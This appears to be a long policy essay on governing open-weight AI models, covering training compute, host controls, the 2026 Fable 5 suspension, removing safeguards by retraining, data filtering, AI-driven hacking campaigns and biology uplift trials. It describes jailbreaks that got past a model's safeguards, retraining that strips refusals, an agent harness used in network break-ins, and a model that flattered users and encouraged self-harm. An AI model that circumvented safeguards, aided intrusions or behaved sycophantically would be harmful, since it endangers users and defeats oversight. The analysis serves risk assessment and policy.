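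This has worked at moderate sizes. INTELLECT-2, the 32-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, began as a model that Alibaba had already trained, so the network did only the last part of the work. The contributors to Covenant-72B trained theirs from the beginning, on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B needed

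6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about a twelfth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5 and a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The developer with 10,000 chips could do it in 33 hours.

Decentralised training runs are growing quickly, but so are the largest runs of single companies. Prime Intellect's first large run, INTELLECT-1, finished in late 2024 with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10²² operations. Covenant-72B used eight times as many operations some 16 months later, a growth rate of nearly fivefold a year. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest runs of single companies grew about fourfold a year. If both rates held, the thousandfold gap would take decades to close. But two runs are very little evidence for a trend, and a few large contributors could change it. If the gap shrank by a factor of four every year, it would close in five years.

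A decentralised project can matter without catching up with the leaders, because better algorithms also reduce the compute it needs to reach older abilities. If *a* is 3, the compute needed to match the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, would fall to the size of the Covenant-72B run around September 2026. At that scale, authorities could not count on finding a single large building or a single company to question. The contributors would still need powerful chips, though, which come from the same few manufacturers that supply the data centres.

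## What does a regulator lose once a model can be copied?

Controlling chips mainly affects who can train a model. Once a model exists, how much a regulator can control it depends on who has the weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can read requests, refuse them or stop serving a customer, and a government can order it to do any of these.

### The powers of a host

A company that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, limit how many requests they make, close accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that the company loses all these powers over downloaded copies.

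That is true of the developer, but many people use large open-weight models through a commercial host, which can monitor its own customers and cut them off.

| Power | Closed model on its developer's servers | Open-weight model on a commercial host | Copy on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Developer | Host, for its own customers | Nobody |
| Identify users | Developer, in part | Host, in part | Nobody |
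| Limit requests | Developer | Host | Only the hardware sets a limit |
| Update safeguards | Developer, for everyone at once | Host, on its own service | The user, if willing |
| Withdraw the model | Developer | Host, from its own service | Only the machine's owner |

A commercial host can restrict only the use of its own service. A customer it turns away can try another host, or rent chips and run the same model file.

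In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could not have reversed it in the copies people already had.

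### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

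According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to stop every foreign national from using either model. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check people's nationality as they used the models, so within hours it cut off all customers from both. Its other models stayed available.

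The Commerce Department relaxed its order in stages. On 26 June it let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again. The list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The permission also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

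By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but stops more programming requests that are harmless. The company also promised government testers early access to its most capable future models.

It is unclear how much danger the suspension averted. Anthropic said that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government gave no public reasons at the time, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. If Anthropic was right, the order achieved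 little, because it left those other models in use.

The new classifier illustrates how a host's powers reinforce one another. Suppose a filter stops a forbidden request 99 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent. Someone who can try 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If the host closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5 per cent per account, and the attacker needs 14 accounts for an even chance. How hard it is to open 14 accounts depends on how well the host checks identities. When someone runs a private copy, no host can count the attempts or cut off access.

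The government's legal authority was less certain than its practical power. American export rules cover the "release" of a technology to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a question is probably not a release, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best and that its application to remote use is much less clear. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote use, which suggests they did not already cover it. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but Anthropic had complied on the day it received the order.

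A government can therefore switch off a hosted model in an evening, for good or bad reasons. In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." People who fear concentrated power more than misuse will see the loss of this control as an advantage of open weights.

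### If the model had been open

If an American company had instead published the weights of an equally capable model on 9 June, a laboratory in São Paulo could have downloaded them the next day. When the order arrived on 12 June, the company could have deleted the file from its website, Hugging Face could have removed its listing, and American cloud companies could have stopped serving the model to foreigners. But the laboratory's copy would still have worked, and its staff could have passed it to anyone. A new classifier would not have affected them either, because a classifier is a separate program that runs alongside the model.

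Even a three-day wait for the order would have been too long. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of about 100,000 downloads a day, the model would have been downloaded about 300,000 times before the order arrived. Many of those would have been repeat or automatic downloads, but one surviving copy is enough to make more.

The order might not have applied to such a model. The Harvard Law Review notes that the export rules exempt software that is already widely distributed. Reddie adds that open-weight models have so far escaped export licensing because nobody can contain them in practice once they are public. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule for weights from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covered only certain advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

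Export law is easiest to apply to model weights while their developer keeps them private. A government that wants to stop an open release has to act before publication, so it must know what the model can do before the public does. It also needs jurisdiction over the developer. An American order cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China, though it can affect what American companies do with the model afterwards.

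### A chain across four countries

Responsibility is hardest to assign when several people have handled a model. Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model. A programmer in Brazil fine-tunes it to write persuasive letters in the style of a bank and uploads the new version under a pseudonym. A German company offers that version as a paid service, and a customer in Canada uses it to cheat pensioners out of their savings.

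The Chinese developer can't stop the fraud. Its government could have required it to test the model before publication and document the results, but those results would describe a different model from the one in Canada. Toh and Jain stress that safety tests on an original model provide little information about its modified descendants. If the law made developers liable for everything anyone did with any descendant, few would publish weights. A narrower duty to test for reasonably foreseeable misuse would be easier to meet.

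The Brazilian programmer knows what he changed and is in the best position to test it. The law can give him duties of his own, as EU law already does for some people who modify models, but finding him is harder. Casper and colleagues describe methods for working out which models descend from which by comparing their weights, so investigators might be able to trace the German company's model back to the Chinese one. That would identify the model's ancestor but not the person who changed it. Modifiers can also cause harm further down the chain without the host's knowledge, for example by training a hidden fault into the model.

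The German host is the easiest of the four to regulate because it has an address, a bank account and a record of its customers, and can stop serving a model the day a court orders it to. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule* required a cloud company to ask about a customer's plans if that customer might send controlled weights abroad. If the customer intended to export the model, the company had to apply for a licence or explain the customer's obligations. A similar duty could apply to a host that lets strangers upload modified models.

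Businesses that build products on a hosted model can have duties too. After the Fable order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that might pass requests to the model and to check which foreign employees could use it. Its guidance, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), treats an automated program that sends requests as seriously as a person who logs in.

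Governments can also use contracts to restrict how companies use a model. According to the blog Interconnected, Peter Harrell, an export-control expert and former Biden administration official, thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the US government forbid American companies from simply downloading and running a Chinese model, because the download might count as an exempt transfer of information. If a company needs a contract with the developer, as large hosts of Kimi K3 do, the government could more easily restrict that contract.

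Canadian law applies to the Canadian customer's fraud whatever tool he uses. If he ran the model on his own computer, no host would be involved and nobody else would see his requests. The police would still have the letters, bank transfers and victims' complaints, which is how they catch most fraudsters. Prosecuting people after the fact works fairly well for harms that are frequent and individually small, but not for a weapon that could kill thousands of people the first time someone used it, because the harm would be done before there was evidence against the user.

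### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Developers can publish their filters along with a model, and a responsible company may welcome them, but a private user need not run them. The only safeguards that every copy contains are those in the weights. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use "unlearning" (further training meant to make a model forget something), or remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

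People who have the weights can remove any of these safeguards with enough effort. A developer can only hope to make this slow and expensive. Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked such models, the best withstood only several hundred steps of retraining, where each step is one round of adjustments to the weights.

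Filtering the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove after a model's release. A model acquires most of its knowledge in the first and largest round of training. Removing knowledge is difficult after that, and further training often seems to hide it instead, which would explain why it takes so little effort to recover. If the model never had the knowledge, someone has to teach it from scratch.

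Kyle O'Brien and others tested this in 2025. They used a multi-stage filter to remove material relevant to biological weapons from training data, then trained models on the rest. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the training compute, though it also removed many harmless documents. The filtered models withstood thousands of steps of retraining. That looks far better than several hundred, but the comparison is somewhat biased towards filtering, because the lower figure comes from attacks by outsiders and the higher one from the inventors' own tests. Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, acknowledge in their review that even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable material for the retraining may be the bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how big.

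Filtering has worked best when researchers removed a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on simple tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. OpenAI's researchers tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filter may matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily compare attempts. Nor does anyone know whether filtering can work for hacking, the danger the government cited in the Fable case, since a model learns to attack and to defend computers from much the same material.

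A filtered model can also get the missing information from outside its training data. When O'Brien and his colleagues gave theirs a text that contained the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper, it could answer questions about biological threats. An AI agent with web access could find such texts by itself. Filtering might still offer some protection, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models.

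Another idea is to train a model on false information about dangerous procedures, so that anyone who followed its instructions would fail. So far, researchers have struggled to make the model still give the false information when a question is asked differently, and to keep the training from distorting its answers about related, harmless subjects.

### Testing before release

A developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, so it has to find out beforehand what a determined misuser could turn the model into. As well as testing the version it plans to publish, the developer has to retrain a copy to be as harmful as possible and measure the result. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

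*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang also reports that OpenAI's researchers concluded the release could add something to the biological abilities already available, and that the company then published the weights.

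The decision to release gpt-oss is easier to defend in terms of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If two Chinese models could do nearly the same, withholding gpt-oss would have protected few people. But a developer that compares its model only with the latest open release can always find that it adds little. If ten developers in turn each publish a model two points better than the last, public models improve by 20 points, although no single release made a large difference. Also comparing each release with a fixed level of danger would keep developers from overlooking the total increase.

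David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month Anthropic admitted that it could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could release the model anyway, watch how people used it and withdraw it if necessary. A developer of open-weight models that gets an equally uncertain result has to decide whether to release the model knowing that it cannot withdraw the copies people download.

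A developer can put off the decision to release a model's weights. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing the model in stages, perhaps to a few testers and then through a hosted service, with the weights to follow only if nothing alarming happens. A developer could also publish part of the model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody else could run the whole model alone. The model would run slowly, because the two parts have to exchange data constantly, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encrypting the model could also preserve some control, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, while leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more. A trial on a hosted service is simpler. It will reveal a good deal about ordinary users but less about people who plan to misuse the model, because they have good reason to wait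 for the weights.

### Closed models are not secure either

Defenders of open weights reply that developers of closed models can't keep their promises of control. Thieves can steal weights, customers can get around safeguards, and rivals can distil a model by training their own on its answers. A closed model led the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic, which develops closed models, said that it is probably impossible at present to make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that bypass its safeguards), and that someone will probably find one that works on a wide range of requests.

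A developer whose model leaks the way Meta's first Llama model did loses as much control as if it had published the weights. But a developer can make theft less likely by spending more on security, whereas publication is certain to make the weights available to everyone. A thief may also keep the file private, so fewer people can misuse it.

A closed model can be misused too, but its developer can respond afterwards. Researchers have removed a closed model's protections through its developer's customisation service. Toh and Jain point out that the developer can detect such an attempt and revoke the customer's access, which nobody can do when the same thing happens on a private machine. To do this, the developer has to monitor how the model is used. Anthropic required customers of Fable to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly so that it could study jailbreaks, and some customers probably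 disliked this. A host that keeps no records and never checks who its customers are cannot use most of these powers in practice.

The objection is most persuasive for abilities that open-weight models already have. A government gains little by making Anthropic withdraw a model if anyone can download another that does the same thing. For an ability that only closed models have, a host's control can make a difference until open-weight models catch up, which in hacking has recently taken four to seven months. After that, the host can still turn away a dangerous customer, but the customer can use an open-weight model instead.

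## Does wide access help attackers or defenders more?

Publishing a model's weights makes the same tool available to a hacker and a hospital's security staff on the same day. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on the kind of harm, what attackers could already do without the model, and how quickly and cheaply defenders can respond.

### What an open model adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) assess the marginal risk of open models, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could do with closed models, web search or other alternatives. For example, a model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same facts.

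"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. One of its worked examples is sexual images of real people made without their consent.

1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Individuals and groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram turn photographs of acquaintances or celebrities into sexual images.
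2. Work out how serious the problem would be without open models. People had faked such images in Photoshop for years, and users of one Telegram bot, which ran on older AI methods, had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. List the existing defences. The software was already too widespread for anyone to stop people making the images, but social networks could remove them, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals between platforms.
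4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse. Someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict one particular person, and people with no technical skill can then use that version. A closed service can block such requests, but users of an open model can easily get around the block. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents with real victims.
5. Consider how easily new defences could contain the extra harm. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically withdraw them. Authorities can still go after versions made for sexual images and the sites that distribute them, though anonymous and encrypted channels make this harder.
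6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain. Even if future models had safeguards that nobody could remove, people could go on misusing the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here. The same seems to be true of sexual images of children. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images, citing 2024 work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material. Defenders gain very little from these models, because platforms don't need an image generator to remove images.

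Evidence for other harms was weaker in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found that six had left out or only partly covered some of the steps in their method for assessing risk. They concluded that these studies alone could not show that open models had increased the risk, but not that the warnings were wrong. They also acknowledged that their method doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its harms and can't account for unforeseen dangers.

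### Attacks on computer networks

Kapoor and colleagues also examined, as an example, the use of AI to find flaws in software, and judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model to do it. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

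By late 2026 there was much more evidence of hackers using AI, though mostly to break into networks, a broader task than finding flaws. On 29 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies and American defence companies. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group used a harness called ARTEX, which ran mostly on a DeepSeek model. A main agent assigned work to other agents, which kept a shared record of their findings, while a human operator gave instructions at important points.

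CrowdStrike confirmed that the group went on to work inside the networks of nine organisations. The figure of about 140 compromised targets in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if they sound serious, but even nine successful break-ins in 11 days is a lot for a single campaign.

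The group used familiar techniques, and AI mainly let it work faster and attack many targets at once. A CrowdStrike executive said that a hacker at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Speed can make up for a low success rate. If each attempt on a network has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 2 per cent chance of getting in. Working 37.5 times as fast would allow 750 attempts in the same time and raise that chance to 53 per cent. In practice, defenders may notice so many attempts and block them, which is one reason monitoring matters more as attacks speed up.

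It is less clear how much open weights contributed. Vapor Panda may have run a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model or used it through an online service, whose operator could have closed the account. The group also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In a separate campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, the security company Deepwatch found hackers using DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands. Open weights added little if closed models would have served these groups equally well, but they provided a fallback if closed developers would have detected and banned the groups.

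The harness was also easy to copy. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of its misuse, but iTnews reports that copies were still circulating, along with a commercial edition. Extortion gangs had been using ARTEX since late August.

There is less evidence of defensive use. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who used language models to improve a tool that tests software for flaws, and Google's use of them to explain what malicious files do. In 2026 Hugging Face's staff used a version of GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on their company. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. None of these accounts includes a figure for attacks prevented. When an attack fails because someone has already fixed the flaw, there is no victim or investigation to count, as there would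 be after a break-in. The public record therefore probably understates what defenders have gained, though it also leaves out undetected hackers.

### The laboratory trial

To estimate how much AI could help someone carry out a biological attack, researchers test how much it helps beginners with harmless laboratory work that uses similar skills. In the largest public trial, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

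*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which a statistician randomly assigned participants to two groups. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.) Both groups could use the internet, but only one, with 77 people, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 people could not use AI. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory methods or told them which materials to choose. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless laboratory virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

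Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The models were closed but ran without safety classifiers, so they are a reasonable substitute for open-weight models.

The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbots gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

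The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect but there were signs of a modest one.

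AI helped beginners much more when they worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a person. On a virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22 per cent and beginners with AI 28 per cent, while the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* in the Hindustan Times.

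The gap between computer and laboratory results has two possible explanations. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as recognising healthy cells by eye, which is hard to learn from text. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice, which better models could correct.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) supports the second explanation with evidence from the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces before they could assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. But many had asked for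 several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29).

The 29 may have been more able than the others, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have raised everyone to that rate. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models could find a larger effect. Agents might also do more than chatbots, because they can plan and use other software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, says that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

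But the trial may also have made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The laboratory was already equipped and stocked, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from beginning to end. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results either as a worst-case estimate or as evidence that a beginner could complete such a project alone.

Even a large effect in the laboratory wouldn't raise the risk of attacks by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made success in the laboratory five times as likely. This estimate is only a judgement, but it reflects the other things an attacker needs, including materials, money, secrecy and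 a wish to kill strangers.

### What favours attack or defence

Even if open models help attackers and defenders equally with the technical work, defenders could still lose if they take longer to act, have to spend far more on protection than attackers spend on attacks, or have to stop every attack.

| Harm | Time to repair | Who pays for defence | Is one success enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in through a software flaw | Often days or weeks, but years on neglected machines | The software's maker and every organisation that uses it | Usually not, except against vital systems |
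| Sexual image of a real person | Platforms can delete copies but can't make people forget them | Platforms, police and the victim | Yes, for the victim |
| Deliberate pandemic | Probably a year or more for a vaccine | Almost everyone | Yes |

Software gives defenders several advantages. A company can search its own code for flaws before publishing it, while an outsider may see only the finished program. The company can send a fix to millions of customers at almost no cost. It can also use several layers of protection, so a flaw in one doesn't expose everything. Kapoor and colleagues argue that automated analysis of signs of attack helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access to their own systems.

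But an attacker needs only one usable flaw, and a fix protects only the organisations that install it. Vapor Panda broke into a Greek government body with authentication keys from a 2022 file, which staff had apparently not changed since. Preventing that required no advance in AI. Help Net Security also describes a smaller campaign in which hackers used AI agents against schools and other educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. They took over accounts with full control of the network within three to four days of installing the agent. Organisations like these can download the same models as a bank, but they may have nobody with the time to use them.

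A group of companies and organisations argued in a July 2026 letter on open weights that defenders need AI as good as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on the company's website. He agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, and opposed a ban on them. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example was biology. He argued that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case".

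Amodei's point about time is stronger than his point about ability. Covid-19 vaccines came unusually fast, but Britain's public vaccination programme still began about 11 months after the virus's genome was published in January 2020, and getting doses to most of the world took longer. AI could speed up vaccine design, but trials, manufacturing and delivery all take time. By contrast, the Active Site trial does not support the idea that mid-2025 models made such weapons easy to produce. He was writing about more capable models, and said that testing before release should answer the question.

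Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, so his argument needs careful examination, but that doesn't make it wrong. A better objection is that vaccines aren't the only defence against a pandemic. Masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks can work against many diseases, including unfamiliar ones, and governments can prepare them in advance. These measures would reduce the attacker's advantage if they were in place everywhere, but giving everyone a better biology model doesn't put them in place.

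### How much can defenders do in four to seven months?

The adaptation period is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, defenders can prepare until open-weight models catch up. In hacking, catching up has recently taken about four to seven months.

How much protection that buys depends on when defenders start. Suppose that a new closed model can find serious flaws in a common program. Defenders need one month to search for the flaws and half a month to write fixes. After that, half of the machines that are still vulnerable install the fixes each month. If open-weight models catch up after *L* months, and defenders start *d* months after the closed model appears, then

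share of machines still vulnerable = (½)^(*L* − *d* − 1.5)

| When defenders start | Open models catch up after 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 18% | 2% |
| Two months later | 71% | 9% |

The assumptions about repair are illustrative, but they show why early access for defenders could matter as much as a few extra months of lag. The formula understates the risk to neglected machines, since some owners never install fixes. Publishing a fix can also help attackers find the flaw it repairs. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that Chinese-linked groups had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of the release of a public "proof of concept" (a demonstration that a flaw can be used). Organisations that wait a month to update are exposed for most of that month, even if the software's maker did everything right.

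If a vaccine took 11 months to develop and start distributing, as with Covid-19, it would arrive four to seven months after the same period ended, even if work began on the first day. That work can't begin until somebody knows which virus to target. The adaptation period is therefore more useful for general preparation, such as improving ventilation or storing protective equipment. The period may also be shorter in biology than in hacking. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, for instance, almost matched one of the company's leading closed models on practical biology.

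Some developers already give defenders early access, as Anthropic has done with its Mythos models. In biology, OpenAI launched the Rosalind Biodefense programme in May 2026. Access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, requires a review of the customer, according to *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

Such programmes are most useful if the selected organisations maintain systems that everyone else depends on. When a maintainer fixes a widely used program, a small school that installs the update benefits without using the AI model itself. The school gains much less if a bank uses its early access only to protect its own network. The developer or a government also has to choose who gets access, and may choose large customers or its own country's companies.

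Open-weight developers can lengthen the adaptation period by holding back dangerous abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. It isn't clear how long these reductions last once other people can retrain a model. A Chinese safety researcher told the journalists that removing attack material from training was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect".

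All of this depends on closed developers reaching the dangerous ability first and recognising it. If an open-weight model reached it first, or if nobody noticed what a closed model could do until others had matched it, defenders would have no adaptation period.

Screening DNA orders would protect against some biological attacks whichever model came first. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before sending anything. AI can explain a procedure to a beginner, but the beginner still has to obtain the materials, a task that Active Site's trial left out. Screening can therefore stop someone even if no model has refused to help them. It works well only if nearly all suppliers do it, because otherwise a rejected customer can try another company, and it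 doesn't cover laboratories that make their own DNA.

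## What do nuclear technology, biotechnology, encryption, file sharing and printed guns show?

A company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous buyer because someone has to make and ship the DNA. Governments have faced similar situations, in which knowledge spread easily but something needed to use it sometimes did not. People debating open-weight models most often compare them with nuclear technology, biotechnology, encryption, file sharing and printed guns. Control worked far better in some of these cases than in others.

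The same five questions help to explain why: whether the technology needs a scarce material, how much another copy costs, whether outsiders can see people using it, how many parties have to comply, and what control achieved.

### Nuclear weapons

In the mid-1960s, Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information. They had a credible design within about three years.

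They had no way to build it, because they lacked the material. An atomic bomb needs plutonium, which reactors produce, or uranium that consists mostly of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only 0.711 per cent of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. At 90 per cent purity, that means about 28 kilograms of enriched uranium. If the enrichment plant leaves 0.3 per cent in its waste, each kilogram of product takes

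(90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 218 kilograms

of natural uranium. One bomb therefore takes about six tonnes, and several thousand simple centrifuges would need about a year to separate it. A second bomb takes as much again. Bostrom's imaginary bomb of glass, metal and a battery was frightening because it removed this obstacle.

Inspectors can look for material and plants on this scale. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects civil power stations and research reactors to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to military use, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains. Most of that work rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their weapons if they promised to negotiate about disarmament. Every other member gave up the right to build them in return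 for help with nuclear energy. Though rivals in almost everything else, the two superpowers both expected many new nuclear states and worked together to prevent them, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

President Kennedy had warned of that wave on 21 March 1963, when four countries had the bomb. He feared there would be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to Gard (2012) in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*. Later in the same press conference he mentioned 25. By 1975, six countries had tested a nuclear weapon, and Israel probably had nuclear weapons too. In January 2026 there were nine nuclear-armed states, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*.

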